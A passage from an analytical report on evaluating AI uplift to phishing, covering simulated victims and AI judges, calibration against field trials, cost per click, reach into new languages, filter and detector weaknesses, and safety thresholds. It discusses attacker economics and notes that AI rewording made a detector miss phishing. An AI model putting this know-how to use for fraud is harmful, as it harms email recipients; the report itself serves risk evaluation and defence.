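Both comparisons with real clicks come from the United States, and their published examples and email titles are in English. *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a lab study of how people look at phishing emails, used an Italian questionnaire on security awareness and 106 emails balanced by topic, length and warning signs. A set like that with field click rates would allow a similar check in another language.

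Such a check is needed because a rating task may especially distort the effect of language. People who are told that some of a survey's emails are fake, and then see several in their own language, have less reason to believe, as many of the Melanesian staff did, that scammers don't use that language. Ratings could therefore show little gain from an own-language email that would fool many people in an inbox. The English–Japanese experiment avoided this problem by using honest emails, but it measured only intentions.

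### AI models as victims and judges

Simulated victims are even cheaper. Meta published a test of this kind for its Llama 3 models in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). One AI model invented a victim's job, interests, location and cultural background. Another played that victim in a conversation with the model under test, which tried to get the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a harmful attachment. An AI judge then scored 250 conversations for each model tested.

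To check the judge, four people rated the persuasiveness of ten conversations from each of five models. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89), which shows that the judge rates persuasion roughly as people do. But they rated the same simulated conversations as the judge, so the check doesn't show that a real person would have responded as the simulated victim did, a limitation that Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

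*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the judge in the test counted 24% of attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, but only 14% of those by the 405-billion-parameter model. With 250 conversations each, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model also played both the victim and the judge, so its higher score may reflect a bias toward its own style. An evaluator can test for this by repeating the conversations with victims and judges from other developers.

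Simulated people can also change how the model under test behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the version told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the version that wasn't. They think this probably happened because the simulated participants conversed differently. But they could also give the AI more aggressive instructions when no real person would see the replies, so the switch to simulated participants may not explain the whole increase.

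A more direct test is to check whether an AI judge can tell which arguments changed real people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found only slight agreement. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Models with this bias would probably underrate a plea for help like the church email.

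*Ψ-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging. Its AI judge gave higher scores to replies that had changed someone's view in real debates than to replies that hadn't. The two results may be compatible, because *Ψ-Bench* measured only whether the judge ranked successful replies above unsuccessful ones. A judge that predicts success far too often can still rank replies correctly, but it will have a low kappa.

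In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge picking the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Comparing these figures makes the AI look better than it is, because a majority is more consistent than one person. If each rater picks the more popular argument 67% of the time, two raters will agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). The AI's 72% is therefore more fairly compared with 67%, and is still a respectable result.

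AI judges therefore look most useful for sorting large numbers of messages before people see them. They are much less suitable for measuring tailoring, because a simulated Tongan victim's warm response to a Tongan email may show only how the model has learned to portray Tongans.

### Calibrating a cheap test on a small field trial

An evaluator can make a cheap test more useful by running it alongside a small field trial and measuring how the two sets of results relate. The trial doesn't always have to be run through an employer. The field experiment behind the suspicion test recruited volunteers for a study of internet use and sent phishing emails to the addresses they had registered. The volunteers had agreed to install a browser plugin that recorded their clicks, which may have made them more careful than usual.

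Let q be the share of people who say they would click on an email and p the share who do. A simple calibration assumes a straight line between their log-odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + γ × ln[q / (1 − q)]

If γ is 1, a change in stated intentions means an equal change in the log-odds of clicking. If γ is 0, stated intentions are useless for predicting clicks. In this invented example, the evaluator surveys people about three emails but sends only the first two, to 2,000 recipients each:

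| Email | Say they would click | Do click |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 30% | 4% |
| Own language | 50% | 6% |
| Own language and personal details | 60% | 7.3% (predicted) |

The odds ratio between the first two emails is 2.33 in the survey and 1.53 in the field, so γ = ln(1.53) / ln(2.33), or about 0.50. The odds ratio between the third email and the first is 3.5 in the survey, so the predicted field odds ratio is 3.5 to the power of 0.50, or about 1.88. If the first email has a click rate of 4%, the predicted rate for the third is 7.3%.

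This prediction is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for γ runs from 0.16 to 0.85, so the predicted click rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 10.7%, even if the 4% were known exactly. The calculation also assumes that personal details affect stated intentions and clicks in the same proportion as language does.

The evaluator should therefore test the prediction by sending the third email as well. Sending that email and the plain one to about 780 recipients each would distinguish 7.3% from 4% with 80% power. If the third email gets only 4%, the calibration doesn't work for personal details, which need a separate field test.

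With more lures, the evaluator can check this for each kind of tailoring by adding a term to the formula:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + γ × ln[q / (1 − q)] + δL

L is 1 for emails in the recipient's own language and 0 for those in English. If δ is clearly above zero, own-language emails get more clicks than their survey results predict. This would happen if the survey had made people trust the language less.

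Calibration helps little when the proxy is weak. Suppose an evaluator has survey results for hundreds of lures and wants to estimate the average gain in clicks from writing lures in the target's own language. Adjusting for the survey results reduces the number of lures needed in the field by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation across lures between the gain in the survey and the gain in clicks. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half of the lures, but a correlation of 0.22 would save only 5%, which is probably worth less than the survey costs.

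The evaluator also has to repeat the calibration when conditions change. A new workplace may have a different overall click rate, which changes α, and a new language may change γ or δ. Even a software update can change an AI judge's scores, so the evaluator should keep a fixed set of field-tested emails and rescore them with each new version of the judge.

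## Converting click rates into cost, reach and a reported uplift figure

A click rate measures how often one message gets people in one group to click. To estimate how much harm a model could add, an evaluator also needs to know how many people an attacker can reach, how many messages arrive, how many clicks end in a loss, and what the campaign costs.

### Expected victims

The expected number of victims is the chance of a loss per message, from the formula given earlier, times the number of people reachable:

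V = N × d × c × ℓ

N is the number of people the attacker can write to, d is the share of messages delivered, c is the click rate per delivered message, and ℓ combines the steps after the click into the share of clicks that end in a loss. To express uplift per dollar, the evaluator compares two attackers with the same budget B, one using the tailored AI message and one using the baseline:

Extra victims per dollar = (V with AI − V with baseline) / B

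The drill that Czybik and colleagues ran at TU Braunschweig provides most of these terms for AI-personalized emails:

| Term | Value | How well we know it |
|---|---|---|
| People reachable | 4,010 of 7,741 staff | Counted, at one university |
| Share delivered | 96.0% | Measured, but the spam filter had orders to let the emails through |
| Click rate | 10.4% | Measured, on staff who knew a drill was coming |
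| Share of clicks that become losses | None | A guess |
| Cost per email | $0.03 | Estimated from search fees and an assumed price for renting hardware |

If all 4,010 people got a personalized email, about 400 would click. In the same population, the two generic emails had a delivery rate of 91.2% and a click rate of 5.9%, which would give about 214 clicks. Personalization would therefore add about 186 clicks.

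Estimating how many victims those clicks would produce requires a value for ℓ, which nobody has measured. Heiding and colleagues used conversion rates from marketing, which measure the share of website visitors who do what the site wants, such as buying something. The median is 2.35%, and industry averages range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. The 186 extra clicks would therefore produce 1.1 extra victims at the lowest rate, 4.4 at the median and 14.7 at the highest. There is no particular reason to expect people to give passwords to a phishing site at the rate they buy things online, and Heiding and colleagues, who chose these rates for lack of anything better, warn that rates for crime may differ.

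The value of ℓ also depends on the target's defences. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) states that requiring a modern second factor at login cuts the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. Two companies with the same click rate could therefore have very different numbers of victims. But more than 97% of the account attacks Microsoft sees are attempts to guess passwords, so the protection against phishing may be weaker than the 99% figure suggests.

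It may also depend on who the attacker chooses. Czybik and colleagues cite a security vendor's estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Taken literally, that makes a spear phishing email well over a thousand times as likely to lead to a breach as an ordinary one. Much of that difference probably comes from attackers picking valuable targets and working on them for weeks, so it would be wrong to apply the ratio to an AI system that writes to everyone with a web page.

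Drills can at least reduce the guesswork by recording what people do after they click. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks as a reason to measure whether people leak credentials or report the attack, as well as whether they click.

### The cost of a click

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches for the 4,010 people. Their language models then ran for about 50 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $100 to rent at $2 an hour. The total of $120 is 3.0 cents per email. (Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, without a breakdown.) About 10.0% of the emails sent got a click, so each click cost about $0.30.

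The researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $350 for 24 clicks, or $14.58 per click, about 49 times the AI's cost. The ratio falls to about 9 at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use for low-paid attackers, because each click on a handwritten email then costs $2.66.

Both figures cover only researching and writing the emails. An attacker also has to send them, host a fake website and deal with the people who click. Let g be the cost of writing one email, s the cost of sending it, k the click rate per email sent, and h the cost of handling one click:

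Cost per click = (g + s) / k + h

Heiding and colleagues estimate that sender addresses cost about one cent per email. The handling times below are assumptions, again at $30 an hour:

| Costs included | AI | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and writing | $0.30 | $14.58 | 49 |
| Also sending, at $0.01 per email | $0.40 | $14.63 | 37 |
| Also 10 minutes of handling per click | $5.40 | $19.63 | 3.6 |
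| Or 30 minutes of handling per click | $15.40 | $29.63 | 1.9 |

AI makes the writing almost free, so other costs make up nearly all of the cost per click. An evaluation that reports only the cost of writing will therefore overstate how much cheaper the whole crime becomes. The cost of handling victims' replies could also fall if a model answers them, but that capability would need to be tested separately.

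Developing the system also costs money. Heiding and colleagues put their development time at 260 hours, worth $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. Spreading that over the 3,310 emails in Braunschweig would add about $49 to every click and make AI more expensive than writing by hand. The AI would break even at roughly 11,000 emails. The 260-hour estimate dates from 2024, and building such a system probably takes less time with today's coding models.

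Bulk phishing with generic emails is still the cheapest way to get a click. A generic email costs almost nothing to write and one cent to send, so at a click rate of 5.3% per email sent, a click costs $0.19. That is less than half the $0.40 for a click on an AI-personalized email.

Personalization pays when an attacker wants more clicks from a limited list of people. The extra clicks in Braunschweig cost about $0.65 each (95% confidence interval about $0.45 to $1.16, counting only chance variation in clicks). Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish earns $136, which makes a click worth $0.82 at their lowest conversion rate and $3.20 at the median. An attacker at the lowest rate would barely profit from personalizing, and ten minutes of handling per click would eliminate the profit at either rate.

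### Reaching people in new languages

A ratio of click rates leaves out everyone the attacker couldn't write to before. Suppose an attacker who writes only English can target 10,000 people who work in English, of whom 5% click. Another 40,000 people work in other languages and ignore English email. With AI, the attacker can write to all 50,000, and 5% click in every language:

| | People reachable | Click rate | Clicks |
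|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| With AI | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 |

The ratio of click rates is 1, but the attacker gets five times as many clicks. If s is the chance that a message sent to one person ends in a loss (d × c × ℓ), the uplift has two parts:

Extra victims = N₀ × (s with AI − s with baseline) + (N₁ − N₀) × s with AI

N₀ is the number of people attackers could reach before AI, and N₁ is the number they can reach afterwards. A trial that sends both versions to people who read English measures only the first part, which is zero here. Calculating the second part requires estimates of how many people read each language at work and how many of them attackers could already write to.

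The second part shrinks when we account for older translation tools. If emails translated with those tools would have got 3% of the 40,000 people to click, the attacker could already have had 1,700 clicks in total. AI would then add 800 clicks rather than 2,000, an increase of about half. The gain in reach is probably largest in small languages, where the older tools were weakest, although each of these languages adds fewer people.

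The attacker also has to be able to send 50,000 emails. An attacker limited to 10,000 would gain nothing from the new languages unless their speakers clicked more often than English readers, as staff in the Melanesian trial did for requests from individuals.

Such limits seem to matter in practice. Microsoft disrupted the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a phishing platform, in early March 2026. *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the platform accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025 and 1.2 million in June 2026, after the disruption.

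Microsoft calls this a 92% decline since the operation began, but its reported monthly changes imply that volume had already fallen to about 8.7 million by February. The decline since then is about 86%, which is still very large, and it happened while language models were as easy to get as before. Some of the platform's customers probably moved elsewhere, so phishing as a whole must have fallen by less.

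### Do criminals use AI to translate?

Language and cultural tailoring almost certainly boost AI social engineering, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Microsoft includes language translation in a chart of ways AI can augment cyberattacks, but gives no figures. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international assessment of AI risks that documents growing criminal use of AI for scams and fraud. The assessment found little evidence so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale.

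The closest evidence of a trend comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2025 report on data breaches cites a partner's data showing that AI-generated text in malicious emails doubled over two years, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Without a starting share, the doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The figure also doesn't separate translation from other writing, so it's unclear whether it includes human-written emails translated with AI.

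Security vendors make stronger claims. In an opinion article for Khaleej Times (2025), a vice president of the email security company Proofpoint argues that language and culture no longer deter criminals from targeting Arabic speakers. The article reports that 85% of organisations in the United Arab Emirates were targets of business email fraud, up from 66% a year earlier, and suggests that AI translation could be one reason. But it doesn't break those emails down by language, and many companies there do business in English.

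The article's example of non-English fraud is a group that sends French emails about rent payments to people in France and Canada. French has hundreds of millions of speakers, so criminals hardly needed AI to write it. Most of the email fraud Proofpoint tracks is still in English, according to the article, so even if AI has opened up new languages, it hasn't yet changed which language dominates.

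### Filters and detectors in other languages

The Braunschweig drill couldn't measure how many AI-personalized emails would get past a spam filter, because the university had exempted the sending server. Czybik and colleagues also report that the university's filter and security system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails "when exposed to our attacks", but they don't explain how they ran this test or whether the exemption applied. The result fits their view that software can't easily recognise a fluent phishing email from its wording alone.

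Filters also check who sent an email, where its links lead and how many similar messages have arrived. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could have blocked their sender names, which they reused across many emails. In the attack on a financial company described earlier, the filter stopped 1,750 of 1,800 emails. If a filter had stopped the same share of both kinds of Braunschweig email, a click on an AI email would have cost about $14 instead of $0.40, and a click on a human one over $500. The ratio between the two costs would have barely changed, but the number of victims would have fallen by 97%.

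Filters may also do worse in small languages, as mentioned earlier. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested a related problem by asking three AI models to sort emails into phishing and safe. They translated the same 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. These are the shares of legitimate emails that each model wrongly called phishing:

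| Model | English | Average of Bangla, Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

A model that flags everything in Bangla will catch Bangla phishing too, so false alarms let phishing through only indirectly, through how an organisation responds to them. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 emails are phishing and a detector catches 9 of them. With Claude Sonnet 4's error rate for English, it would also flag 24 legitimate emails, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real. With the error rate for the other languages, it would flag 239 legitimate emails, and fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. Most organisations would switch the detector off for those languages or make it less sensitive, and more phishing would then get through.

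Nine phishing emails are far too few to show whether the models also miss more phishing in other languages. A detector that misses a quarter of such emails would still catch all nine about 8% of the time. Machine-translated mail may look odder than mail that people wrote in Bangla or Hindi, which could explain some of the false alarms. A better test would use several hundred real emails of each kind in each language.

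The same caution applies to good results in English. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18.5%.

AI writing can also affect delivery in English. When Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o reword 189 phishing emails in a more professional style, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of them, up from 1 before the rewording. GPT-4o missed 8, and Grok-3, which raised the most false alarms in the translation test, missed none. An evaluator should measure delivery with the filter on for each version of a message, rather than assume d is the same for the AI message and the baseline.

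### A one-page report, tried on a famous figure

Readers can judge an uplift figure only if they know what produced it. The middle column below lists what a one-page report should contain. The last column fills it in for the most widely repeated figure in this field, that AI phishing gets 54% of people to click compared with 12% for other phishing:

| Item | What to report | The 54% and 12% figures |
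|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact models and when the test ran | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing and GPT-4o for research, 2024 |
| Baseline | What the AI message competed with, and how strong it was | One toned-down spam email about a paid workshop |
| Population | Who took part, how many, and what they expected | 101 volunteers from around universities, expecting marketing emails; 26 in each of the two groups |
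| Languages | Languages of the messages and of the recipients | English emails; no comparison of languages |
| Lures | Number of lures and how the evaluator chose them | One for the control group; a separate AI email for each person |
| Action counted | Click, data entry, payment or report | Click |
| Denominator | Messages sent, delivered or opened | People sent an email |
| Difference | Percentage points, with an interval | 42 points (17 to 61) |
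| Ratio | Risk ratio, with an interval | 4.7 (1.5 to 14) |
| Cost | Money and time per message, and what they leave out | $0.04 per email for the models; leaves out the time spent turning clicks into money |
| Untested terms | Every part of the victims formula that rests on a guess | Delivery through a workplace filter; share of clicks that become losses |

The ratio is 4.7 rather than the usual 4.5 because it comes from the counts (14 of 26 and 3 of 26) instead of the rounded percentages. Its interval is so wide that the data are consistent with either a modest or a very large advantage.

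A fair one-sentence summary of Heiding and colleagues' findings would also mention the human experts: "In a 2024 test on university volunteers, 14 of 26 people clicked on AI-written spear phishing, the same rate as for an email by human experts, while 3 of 26 clicked on adapted spam."

Later reports left out most of these details. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* compared a 54% click rate for "AI-automated phishing emails" with 12% for "standard attempts", without mentioning the sample size, the volunteers or the human experts. It cites the original paper in a note, but the surrounding pages are full of data from Microsoft's own monitoring, so a reader could easily think the company had seen these rates in real attacks. In a short summary by Microsoft, the 54% appears on the same page as another figure, which is based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts.

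SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, which cites an article in The Register about Microsoft's report, changed the baseline to "conventional phishing attempts". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* broadened it further to "human ones" in its headline. The human experts' result contradicts that headline. The numbers stayed the same in all these retellings, but the baseline changed from one piece of adapted spam to human phishing in general.

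### The claim of 50 times the profit

Microsoft and SC Media also repeated an estimate by Heiding and colleagues that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The estimate probably comes from their comparison of hourly profits, which were $338.60 for fully automated AI emails and $6.10 for human experts' emails, a ratio of 55. Both figures assume Russian wages and the highest conversion rate, 7.9%. At the lower rates, the experts' emails lose money, so there is no meaningful ratio.

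Nearly all of the gap comes from the time per email, which Heiding and colleagues set at 1 minute for the AI and 30 minutes for the experts. Thirty minutes is reasonable for researching and writing to one person, which took them about 34 minutes when they tried it on four people. But everyone in the experts' group got the same email apart from the name, so the calculation combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of individually written ones.

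Dividing 30 minutes among the 24 people who got the experts' email gives 1.25 minutes each. With that figure, the same calculation gives the experts a profit of about $274 an hour and reduces the AI's advantage from a factor of 55 to 1.2. An attacker facing a more varied group might need 30 minutes per person, but nobody knows whether individually written emails would also get 54% of that group to click.

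Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, which makes every method look too profitable. The omission also inflates the ratio. Adding 10 minutes per click to their original figures reduces it from 55 to about 11.

The break-even point depends heavily on the unmeasured conversion rate. An attacker using AI would recover the development cost and start to profit at 2,859 targets with the highest rate, 10,213 with the median and 54,123 with the lowest. At the same click rate, the attacker could therefore need as few targets as a large company has employees or as many as a small city has residents.

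### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish frameworks defining which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework now includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). This threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, in direct interactions between a person and an AI, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

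A chatbot that talks someone into sending money could fall under this definition. A phishing email that a criminal generates and sends probably wouldn't, because the victim never interacts with the model directly. King's announcement doesn't give a figure for how much uplift would cross the threshold. It is based on the conversation experiments described earlier, whose published materials are all in English. King lists audio, video, images and the ability to act independently as things to test next, but not other languages.

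Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* sorts AI risks into categories, though it is not a safety framework. It puts AI-assisted phishing and translation under traditional cybersecurity, and reserves "dangerous capabilities" for things like helping someone develop chemical weapons. That is a sensible way to assign work inside a company, but fraud could then be left to filters and staff training, with nobody measuring how much each new model adds to it.

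A numerical threshold for phishing would need to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or to one end of the confidence interval. Suppose a developer decided to add safeguards once tailored AI emails got twice as many clicks as generic ones. Among Braunschweig staff with public information, the ratio was 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.5. The rule would require safeguards if it used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the best estimate. A developer who hasn't chosen between them in advance will be tempted to choose whichever gives the result they prefer.

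A threshold based on click ratios would also miss the attacker in the earlier example, whose click ratio was 1 but who got five times as many clicks. A better threshold would be the number of extra victims at a stated budget, calculated for a range of values of ℓ and tested in several languages, including at least one with few speakers.

The baseline has to stay fixed as well. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, five releases that each increase the number of victims by 20% would all look harmless, although together they would multiply it by about 2.5.
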